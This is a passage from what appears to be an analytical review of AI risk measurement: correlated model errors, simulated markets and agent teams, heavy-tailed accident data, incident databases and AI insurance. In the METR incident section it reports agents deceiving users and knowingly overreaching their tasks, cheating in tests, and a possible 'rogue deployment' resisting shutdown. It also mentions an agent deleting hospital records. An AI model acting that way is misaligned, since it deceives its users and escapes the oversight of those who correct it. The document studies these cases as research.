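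In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts the measurements but argues that they cannot support a conclusion about how to govern AI. The measurements require a fixed correct answer, which many real decisions don't have. Kinne is most worried about "epistemic drift", in which a model passes its usual checks while its answers gradually move away from reality.

Measured against an up-to-date answer key, this kind of drift would count as bias. But a hospital or bank may not have such a key, so the correction delay could be very long, and a small error could affect many decisions before anyone noticed it.

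Kinne's evidence for drift is thin, however. It includes a study in which 43% of recalls of AI medical devices cleared by US regulators came within a year of authorization. Such early recalls suggest poor testing before release more than gradual drift. Kinne also has a commercial interest in the problem, having founded a company that is developing a method for detecting drift.

### Different models with the same mistakes

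A hospital could try to guard against one chatbot's bias by using another company's model to check the chatbot's answers. This works only if the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

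Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether models had the same company and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

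Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would probably choose it more often too. If the official answer is wrong, good models will all make the same "mistake". Comparing models with random guessing therefore probably exaggerates how much of the agreement comes from their similarity alone.

Shared errors also make AI systems worse at checking other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Their experiment shows an example of the problem Dung and Mai describe in theory, in which two safeguards fail in the same cases.

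Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which shows how small errors can combine for one person. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% (0.75 to the power 20) would have got none.

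One rejection is a minor setback, but rejection by every employer can keep someone out of work. The simulation doesn't show that all these rejections were mistakes, because accurate models should all reject an unqualified applicant. The experiment also used only 60 résumés.

### A market in which every trader reads the same commentary

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what similar models do when their decisions affect one another. They first asked seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value.

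If an asset worth $120 sells for $100, a sensible trader buys. Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model responded to such gaps between value and price, and subtracted that response from its trades. They then measured whether the remainders were correlated across models.

The models' errors were correlated, and more strongly among more capable models. The figures imply an average correlation of nearly 0.5. Even a very large group of such models would be equivalent to about two independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of independent copies.

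Seven models form only 21 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could strongly affect the result. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a company, but they had few pairs that could reveal one. Their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues did find an effect in much larger samples. Together, the studies suggest that buying from several companies reduces shared errors somewhat but doesn't eliminate them.

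Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The main measure was *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value.

With sound information, the agents improved the market. Tracking error fell steadily as they replaced more of the noise traders. When agents did all the trading, the error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when it detected a gap.

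In another experiment, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. Tracking error rose to between five and seven times the level with noise traders alone. After neutral comments, every trade had moved the price towards its true value. After the misleading ones, only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's trades and 54% of Haiku's did so. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, moved the price in the right direction in 42% of its trades, which is worse than choosing at random.

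The result is a clear case of many modest errors combining into a large one. Each agent made a small trade in the wrong direction, and the trades added up because they shared a trigger. But several features of the experiment limit what it can tell us about real markets:

- The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they follow instructions in their input.
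- Noise traders ignore comments by design and cannot be misled. Human traders who read the same comments would be a fairer comparison.
- Each simulation used copies of a single model, so it did not test whether different companies' models would move the market together.
- Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times with sound information and only three times in the commentary experiment.

Whether such agents make a market safer depends partly on how often shared information is wrong. If they halved the tracking error in ordinary times but multiplied it by six when commentary was misleading, they would reduce the average error as long as commentary was misleading less than about 9% of the time. A regulator might still reject them, because banks that can withstand years of small pricing errors might not survive a month of very large ones.

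### Errors passed between agents

In the simulated market, all the agents received the bad information directly. Errors can also start with one agent and reach others through messages. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases using teams of agents that answered questions from Wikipedia articles. They built the teams from three Qwen models and organized them in six ways, including a chain, a vote and a debate.

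In these teams, a factual error in the input that the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same error lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points when it appeared in only one agent's input and had to spread to the others.

The largest model was the most accurate without false information, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points of accuracy when the error was in the shared input. The size of the drop also depended on how the team was organized. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

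In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through teams with four different layouts and found much wider spread. By the end, between 82% and 100% of the agents had adopted the claim. In the model that best fitted the results, an agent that had adopted it had at most a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it.

Xie and colleagues counted the agents that repeated or relied on a claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. A false claim can spread through a team without changing the team's final answer, for example if it concerns a detail the question doesn't ask about. Teams may also differ in how much evidence they have to contradict the claim. A high rate of spread is therefore not enough to predict a large loss.

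Agents can stop an error only if some step requires them to check for it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that agents working independently corrected none of one another's errors, so those errors passed into the combined result. Adding a checker should help, but less if it uses a similar model and tends to make the same mistakes.

Finding the source of an error can greatly reduce the work needed to repair it. Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions, which reduced accuracy to about 17%. Their method then chose one agent to restore in each team, and accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the undamaged teams' 32%. Choosing the agent whose behavior had changed most worked less well, because an agent's behavior can change a lot just in response to another agent's error.

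### Why laboratory errors don't reveal severity

The 4-point loss of accuracy that Yu and colleagues reported could be trivial or disastrous, depending on what the agents are doing. Suppose shared false information causes 4 extra errors per 100 decisions in a system that makes a million decisions a day. The 40,000 extra errors would cost $40,000 a day if each cost $1, but about $40 million a day if one in 10,000 of them cost $10 million.

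A test of 1,500 questions would almost certainly miss the severe errors, and even if one appeared, a benchmark would count it the same as any other wrong answer. Forecasting methods such as Jones and colleagues' can extend a test to rarer errors, but only for behaviors researchers have already chosen to measure.

Laboratory experiments also leave out most of the people and institutions that affect how severe the harm is. In a real market, an exchange might stop trading before prices moved too far, or frightened investors might sell and make the fall worse. A pharmacist might catch the chatbot's wrong dosing interval, or trust it because a second AI system agreed. These responses could make the harm much smaller or larger than we would expect from the original error alone.

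In most of these experiments, one research team controls every agent and sees every message. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents from different organizations can together cause failures that no single organization can control. If a supplier's agent sends a false stock level to a hospital's ordering agent, the hospital can reject the message but cannot repair the supplier's system. How soon the system is patched then depends on how quickly the two organizations find each other and agree on the cause. A simulation with a single operator doesn't measure this delay.

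Experiments can also restart after every failure. Ross and colleagues' market begins each run with the same price and solvent traders, whereas a real bank that failed in the first crash would not be there for the second. To measure severity more directly, researchers could let agents make errors in a full copy of a company's systems and record how long its staff take to restore service. That would give a realistic estimate of the repair work, but not of the harm to customers who had to wait.

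## What other technologies show about small and large accidents

Laboratory experiments show little about how severe accidents can be, but power grids, nuclear plants and computer networks have decades of records of accidents and the losses they caused. These records bear on three questions about AI: whether a few events do most of the harm, whether small accidents give warning of large ones, and whether preventing small failures can make large ones worse.

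### How much of the harm comes from a few events

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyzes 22 years of blackout reports. The western North American grid had about five blackouts a year of at least 100 megawatts, and roughly a quarter of them exceeded 1,000 megawatts. If cost is proportional to the power lost, that quarter accounted for about 73% of the total cost. Large blackouts also tend to last longer, and allowing for this raised their share to about 92%.

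These estimates depend heavily on the worst event in the record, a loss of 30,390 megawatts. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid, about 150,000 megawatts, raises the large blackouts' share from 92% to 98%. No blackout that large has happened there, but blackouts elsewhere have affected nearly entire countries. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant list one in Chile in February 2025 that affected more than 90% of the population, and one in Cuba in March 2026 that left about ten million people without electricity for about 29 hours.

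Local outages vary just as widely in cost. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) reports tail indices from 0.73 to 1.47 at five US utilities. The highest index, which indicates the thinnest tail, was at a mainly urban utility. At one utility with an index of 0.75, 90% of outages cost less than $2.40 per customer served, while the worst outage in 11 years cost $3,523 per customer.

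Ahmad and Dobson assume that the largest possible loss is a month-long blackout of the whole utility. If the trend continues up to that limit, about 69% of the expected cost of large outages at this utility comes from outages bigger than any it has recorded. A reliable estimate of the ordinary average would take far more data than any utility has, so Ahmad and Dobson advise utilities to average the logarithms of large costs instead. A follow-up, *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), applies the same method to the time customers spend without power.

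The costs of nuclear accidents are even more unequal. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They valued each death at $6 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost. For accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the tail index was about 0.55.

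The worst nuclear accidents may not follow the same statistical pattern as the others. Four releases of radiation, including those at Chernobyl and Fukushima, were much larger than expected from the smaller releases. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers *dragon kings* and suggest that an accident becomes uncontrollable beyond a certain point. The evidence is statistically significant for radiation but weaker for cost, and it comes from very few accidents. If they are right, even a careful extrapolation from small accidents would underestimate the large ones.

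*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of people whose data was lost in each computer security breach. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites studies that put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

Most cyber breaches have one victim, but a faulty AI model could affect thousands of companies, so the closest comparison is with cyber events that have several victims. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* identified more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare. Extrapolating from this pattern, the paper estimates that an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion would happen about once in 206 years. The estimate has to use the number of victims as a stand-in for cost, although events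 with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost.

| Type of loss | Tail index | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear accidents since 1980 | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| People affected per data breach | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Victims per multi-company cyber event | 0.70 to 0.85 | 5 to 7 times |
| Power lost in western North American blackouts | 0.98 | 9.5 times |
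| Cost of outages at five US utilities | 0.73 to 1.47 | 5 to 30 times |

The index is below 1 in every row except the last, where it depends on the utility. An index below 1 means that larger losses contribute more to the expected total than smaller ones do.

### Studies that found thinner tails

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, examined 2,253 American data breaches and concluded that their sizes followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Such a distribution allows enormous losses, but its average is always finite. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent in ten years, and that a few huge cases explained the apparent growth. However, the largest breaches, which matter most here, deviated from their curve.

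Using later data, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found that breaches by hackers were getting worse. They also point out that a breach can't expose more records than the victim holds, so the size of a breach has an upper limit. They cite an estimate that, for breaches of moderate size, cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, which is more slowly than the number of records itself. If that held for large breaches, a tail index of 0.7 for records would become about 0.92 for cost. The tail for cost would still be very heavy, but less extreme than the tail for records.

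There is a similar dispute about blackouts. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that the average blackout size is finite, and that indices below 1 result from fitting the curve to all blackouts instead of only the largest. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), a power law described at most 17% of the recorded failures, depending on the measure. Large blackouts could still cause most of the harm despite being a small minority of events, but the power law did not describe at least 83% of the failures, so those are little help in estimating how large the worst can be.

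Some widely used technologies do most of their harm in small accidents. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and nearly all of them die in crashes that kill only a few people. One driver's mistake rarely causes a crash in another city. But a large blackout requires a network through which failures can spread, and a large cyber event requires victims with something in common. The records therefore don't show that every new technology has heavy-tailed losses. An AI system could resemble cars or power grids, depending on how people connect it.

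### Whether small accidents predict large ones

The best-known claim about small accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American who studied industrial accidents and published it in 1931. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* describes his conclusion that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. He defined an accident without injury as one that damages equipment or materials and may have had the potential to hurt someone.

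Many safety managers took the ratio to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones. That follows if all 330 accidents have the same causes and their outcomes differ only by luck. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* discusses the example of an object falling from a crane, which might kill a person below, graze them or miss. Securing the load prevents all three outcomes.

But a ratio alone doesn't show that small and large accidents share causes. Suppose a refinery has 329 falls and cuts in a decade, and one explosion. Better handrails might prevent 200 of the falls, but they wouldn't make an explosion less likely. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records no longer exist. Later research found that the ratio varies between companies. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant Michael Taubitz calls Heinrich's views a "constraint" on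 people trying to prevent rare, severe accidents. Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, replies that the critics take Heinrich too literally.

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had treated the site's low rate of personal injuries as evidence of safety. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls, which have little to do with the risk of a tower overflowing.

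Yet there had been relevant warnings. According to the board, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents over the previous decade, and the refinery's managers had not investigated them properly. Injury counts would not have included these releases, because vapor that drifts away without igniting hurts nobody.

Aviation has a system for collecting such warnings. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots and controllers describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names. The aviation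 regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

Reports of close calls help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile of each other there, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation, 15,214 times in about three years. In 85 cases they had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The same crossing of routes led to these close calls and to the collision, and regulators had not moved the helicopter route.

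Small accidents are therefore good warnings when the same chain of events could have caused a large one. In their study of data breaches, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette also recommend learning from near misses, which records of financial losses leave out. For the hospital agent that deleted patient records, an earlier deletion attempt blocked by a permission check would have been a useful warning. Spelling mistakes in its reports would have been easier to count but almost useless for judging the danger to the backups.

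### Whether preventing small failures makes large ones worse

Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, studied this question with a computer model of a power grid. In the model, demand for electricity typically grows by about 1.8% a year. Each day, lines can fail at random or because they carry too much power. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were overloaded.

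When a power grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so engineers strengthen few lines and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. Blackouts then become frequent and lead to many upgrades that add capacity. Over time the grid settles near the point where failures of any size can happen, a tendency known as *self-organized criticality*.

If operators become good at handling a few overloaded power lines, a blackout starts only when many lines overload together. Small blackouts become rare, and so do the upgrades that used to follow them. Demand keeps growing, so the grid runs closer to its limits. When a blackout does start, more lines are close to failing, and large blackouts can become more frequent.

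Carreras and colleagues estimated that the western grid's medium-sized blackouts, between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, contributed 60 to expected loss in their units, while large ones contributed 700. Preventing every medium-sized blackout would therefore increase expected loss if it made large ones more than about 9% more frequent. If cost rises only in proportion to the power lost, the figures are 3 and 8, and the threshold is about 38%.

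The result assumes that engineers upgrade lines mainly in response to blackouts. A utility that measured its spare capacity and maintained a fixed amount could prevent small blackouts without gradually operating closer to its limits. Carreras and colleagues acknowledge that some measures reduce blackouts of every size. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) uses another grid model and suggests that maintaining lines before they fail can limit large blackouts.

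*Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation for the heavy tail that involves no thermostat. It proves that a network's failures can inherit a heavy tail from its inputs. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a failure that cuts off one of them is far larger than most failures. In this model, extra capacity generally makes large failures less frequent but leaves the tail index unchanged. For example, an upgrade might halve the chance of a blackout above any large size, but the ratio between the chance of a large blackout and the chance of one ten times as large would stay the same. Preventing failures would then be worthwhile but would not rule out extreme ones.

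Historical data don't establish whether preventing small blackouts has caused large ones. If past blackouts affect later ones through upgrades, their sizes should be correlated over long periods. Carreras and colleagues found a mild correlation of this kind in the eastern North American grid but no clear one in the west. Even the eastern result shows only that later blackouts depend somewhat on the grid's past.

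Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette found a similar pattern in nuclear power. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. The change followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to better training and new emergency procedures. The researchers suggest that these reforms may have suppressed moderate accidents while making extreme ones more likely.

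This evidence is weak. Operators probably also began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without making anything safer. The heavier tail depends heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima, and American reforms almost certainly did not cause the explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a different design.

Forests provide the clearest example outside computer models of how preventing small failures can make large ones more likely. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) describes how putting out small fires, a common policy in the 20th century, allowed vegetation to build up and so increased the risk of large fires. In both forests and the simulated grid, small failures had been removing a hazard, and nobody removed it another way once those failures stopped. Correcting a chatbot's wrong dosing interval does not have this side effect, because wrong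 answers do not prevent worse ones.

### What carries over to AI

Companies that build on the same AI model share a component, as customers of the security company CrowdStrike did when it released a faulty update in 2024. Janicka and colleagues' argument may apply here too. If a few models have most of the users, a failure in one of them will be far larger than a typical failure, however carefully the developer tests the model.

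Some AI systems are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that a failure in one part affects others before anyone can step in. Agents that act on one another's messages resemble a power grid in this way. A chatbot whose users think about its answers before acting on them is more like a car, because its errors are less likely to spread.

AI companies and their customers can also run systems close to their limits. Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 purchases and can spend at most $1,000 on each, so its errors cost at most $1 per purchase on average. Its developer reduces the error rate to one in 10,000, so the customer raises the spending limit to $50,000. Errors can now cost up to $5 per purchase on average, although the agent is ten times as reliable. This is the same mistake the grid operator made, and the customer can avoid it by basing the limit on how large a loss it could withstand.

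These records have no good equivalent to the identical copies of an AI model. Two power lines of the same type differ in age, load and weather, and some nuclear experts consider every reactor unique. Copies of a model tend to fail together, so there might be few medium-sized failures to learn from. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) discusses grid models with this pattern, in which a cascade either stops almost at once or takes down a large part of the system. But a developer can patch every copy of an AI model within hours, while changes to hundreds of different reactors take years.

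AI also changes too quickly for this kind of statistics. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated the tail after 1980 from 59 nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million each, recorded over 34 years. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, and each new model may have abilities, permissions and users that the last one lacked. By the time anyone had recorded 59 severe failures of one model, most of its users would probably have switched to another.

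## Counts of AI incidents and the losses insurers expect

Records of AI failures are newer and thinner than those of blackouts or nuclear accidents. They consist mainly of public lists compiled from news stories and company reports. Insurers have little more data than anyone else, but they have to decide which AI losses to cover and estimate how much a single fault could cost them.

### How an event becomes an incident

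Many published counts come from the AI Incident Database, which, as TIME explains, collects news coverage of AI mishaps. Under its editorial guide, a later article about the same event usually counts as another report, not as a new incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm. This includes near misses but excludes warnings about something that might happen. Within two years of the database's launch, its editors had a backlog of reports that did not meet this definition, and they called these reports "issues".

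The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These totals can still change because the editors keep adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that another monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026. That is about 14 times the database's monthly average for 2025. The gap is probably due more to differences in how the two projects find and define incidents than to any change in AI.

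MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores to the database's reports. A language model rates the harm in several categories, including physical harm and environmental damage. A score of 1 means negligible harm, and scores of 4 or more mean severe or catastrophic harm. An incident's overall severity is its highest score in any category. MIT finds that the model's scores match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' scores match each other, but advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

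The share of incidents scored severe in the tracker depends on the years and kinds of harm a reader selects in its interactive charts. Only one incident in the dataset has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The severity of incidents involving toxic and malicious content has risen over the past seven years.

About half of the incidents were intentional. The AI systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos, and the largest group of incidents involved malicious actors, mainly in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Many of these are not failures, because the scammer was operating the system and intended the harm, so the yearly total could rise by 55% without any AI system becoming less reliable.

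METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The list had 44 incidents in June 2026, and 25 of them involved both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In five cases, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

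The METR list can't be used to calculate how often AI agents misbehave. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A developer that published nothing could be missing from the list even if its agents misbehaved often. METR also grades incidents by how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent, not by how much harm the agent did. An agent that skillfully hid a trivial shortcut could score higher for deception than one that openly deleted a hospital's records.

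### What the counts miss

Journalists report a fatal accident or a lawsuit against Google, but not a wrong date in a summary that a user corrects a minute later. Minor errors are therefore much rarer in the database than in real life. Suppose 10% of the 362 incidents recorded for 2025 were severe, and journalists covered every severe incident but only one minor incident in 1,000. Then 36 severe incidents and about 326,000 minor ones would have occurred, so about one incident in 9,000 would have been severe, rather than one in 10.

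Press attention also changes over time. When AI is in the news, reporters look for more stories about it, so the count can rise even if the number of failures doesn't. As AI becomes routine, similar failures may no longer seem newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that growing under-reporting is the stronger of the two effects. It adds that a failing agent may produce plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally, in which case nobody notices a failure to report.

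Serious failures can also be missing from incident counts. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about them, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that developers never disclosed or noticed.

Each incident also counts once, whatever its size. If 361 incidents cost $10,000 each and one more cost $1 billion, the billion-dollar incident would raise the count by 0.3% but raise the total loss from $3.6 million to just over $1 billion. The database might count the painkiller chatbot's million wrong answers as a single incident, the same as one deepfake of a politician.

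Slow harms such as gradual disempowerment are the hardest to count, so a list of events will tend to make harm from AI look more sudden than it is.

### Four times the incidents, twenty times the use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, attempts to measure AI incidents relative to AI use, much as road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. Its incident index is the average of four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and one set of figures each from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. Its usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts twice. Both indexes start at 1 in 2023.

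From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year, to 3.77 times its 2023 level, while the usage index grew by about 350% a year, to 19.26 times. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, to 19.6% of the 2023 level.

If any one series is removed, the ratio still falls by 2025, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. If two are removed, it falls in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception leaves out both the database and the lawsuits, and the ratio rises there only because the companies published so little in 2023.

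The size of the fall is much less certain, as the study's narrower comparisons show.

| Measure of incidents | Measure of use | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index, 2023–2025 | Combined index | 3.8 times | 19 times | −80% |
| AI Incident Database, 2023–2025 | Business spending on AI models | About 2 times | 25 times | −91% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business spending on AI models | About 3 times | 25 times | −88% |
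| OpenAI's content moderation, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | −12.5% |

Only the last comparison takes both numbers from the same company, and it shows by far the smallest improvement, though over one year rather than two. Even over two years at that pace, the fall would be 23%. But moderation figures also rise when a company looks harder for violations, so the true improvement could be larger. The problem with the business spending comparisons is that most of the incidents involve consumers.

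Measures of use can also mislead. Newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model processes ten times as much text per question and makes the same number of mistakes, its mistakes per unit of text fall by 90%, although the user is no safer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It has only three yearly data points, its incident index counts prevented harms and unproven allegations alongside real harms, and nobody knows how many failures companies keep private. It calls the result "directional but not definitive", which seems fair. The data reasonably support the claim that use has grown faster than publicly known incidents, but not that AI became exactly five times safer.

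The lead author, Cristian Trout, also has a commercial interest in the subject. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the indexes. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* describes the company as an AI insurance and auditing startup. Both findings suit a company that sells AI insurance, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and growth in the largest losses makes insurance look necessary. The study does publish its method and the results that fit its conclusion least well.

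Even if the 80% figure were exact, it would measure how often incidents occur per use, not the expected loss. Total incidents still rose almost fourfold. If the average harm per incident had also risen about fivefold, the expected loss per use would be the same as in 2023, and the total loss would be about 19 times as large.

### Whether the worst losses are growing

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the most harmful incidents are becoming more harmful. Its 2022 example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honor for a customer. Its 2025 example is a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleging that false claims by Google's AI search feature cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The company is seeking at least $110 million, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related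 risks from corporate policies*. The study also cites a growing number of wrongful-death suits and says each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

These are a few selected cases, and the largest figures are demands or predictions, not paid losses. The largest loss on record also tends to grow just because there are more losses. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index *a*, quadrupling their number typically multiplies the largest by 4^(1/*a*). That is a factor of 2.5 at *a* = 1.5 and about 7 at *a* = 0.7, the index that Maillart and Sornette found for data breaches. The jump from one airline refund to a $110 million claim is much bigger than either increase, but both cases were chosen for the study to illustrate the trend.

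The insurance broker Gallagher cites better evidence from MIT's tracker, which shows a steady rise since November 2022 in the number of incidents with direct losses over $1 million. But that number would also rise if AI incidents of all sizes became more common. To show that the tail is getting heavier, researchers would need to find that million-dollar losses make up a growing share of all losses, after allowing for unreported minor ones.

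The capabilities of newer systems are the strongest reason to expect larger losses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first restricted access so that others could repair their software. A model with this ability could do more damage in one incident than a customer-service chatbot, whatever the loss records show. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also cites tests in which AI's capabilities improved faster than its reliability. But the paper's warning about heavy-tailed losses applies if developers and insurers do little to control the worst cases.

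### Why a count can't measure an event that hasn't happened

The AI Incident Database contains no catastrophe that killed a million people, but a few years without one are no more informative than System B's empty 20-year record.

Even a trillion uses of AI without a catastrophe would not be enough to rule one out in the following year. Suppose people used AI that many times last year without a catastrophe, and every use carried the same small, independent chance of causing one. We could then say with 95% confidence that the chance per use was below 3 in a trillion. But if use grows by 350%, as the usage index did, there will be 4.5 trillion uses next year, and that limit would allow an average of up to 13.5 catastrophes.

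Almost nobody expects 13 catastrophes next year, but that is because people know what today's systems can and can't do, not because of the count. It is also wrong to assume that every use is alike, since a trillion harmless answers about recipes don't show how an agent that received access to a power grid yesterday will behave.

Near misses can be informative about a catastrophe that would begin in the same way. Some of METR's 44 incidents came close to the severity needed to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without authorization. METR judged that keeping such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. These findings are more useful than the incident count because they identify a dangerous kind of conduct and what currently limits it. But METR's judgement applies to the models it observed,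 and might not hold for more capable ones.

Insurers have priced rare events with little data before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that nuclear insurers rated incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. It recommends similar technical tests for AI agents. Inspectors can find a missing backup before anyone loses data. Their findings can also help insurers judge the chance of a disaster, but if that chance is very small, insurers could not check their estimate against their own losses.

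### One large loss or a thousand at once

In a November 2025 interview with the *Financial Times*, Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, described the loss that worries insurers most. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a fault at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. Some reports of the interview give ten thousand instead. The Decoder's version is "1,000 or 10,000", so the other outlets probably each repeated only one of the two figures.

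Either number is alarming only if the individual losses are large. Ten thousand losses of $40,000 would total $400 million, which Kalinich says the industry can handle, but at $5 million each they would total $50 billion.

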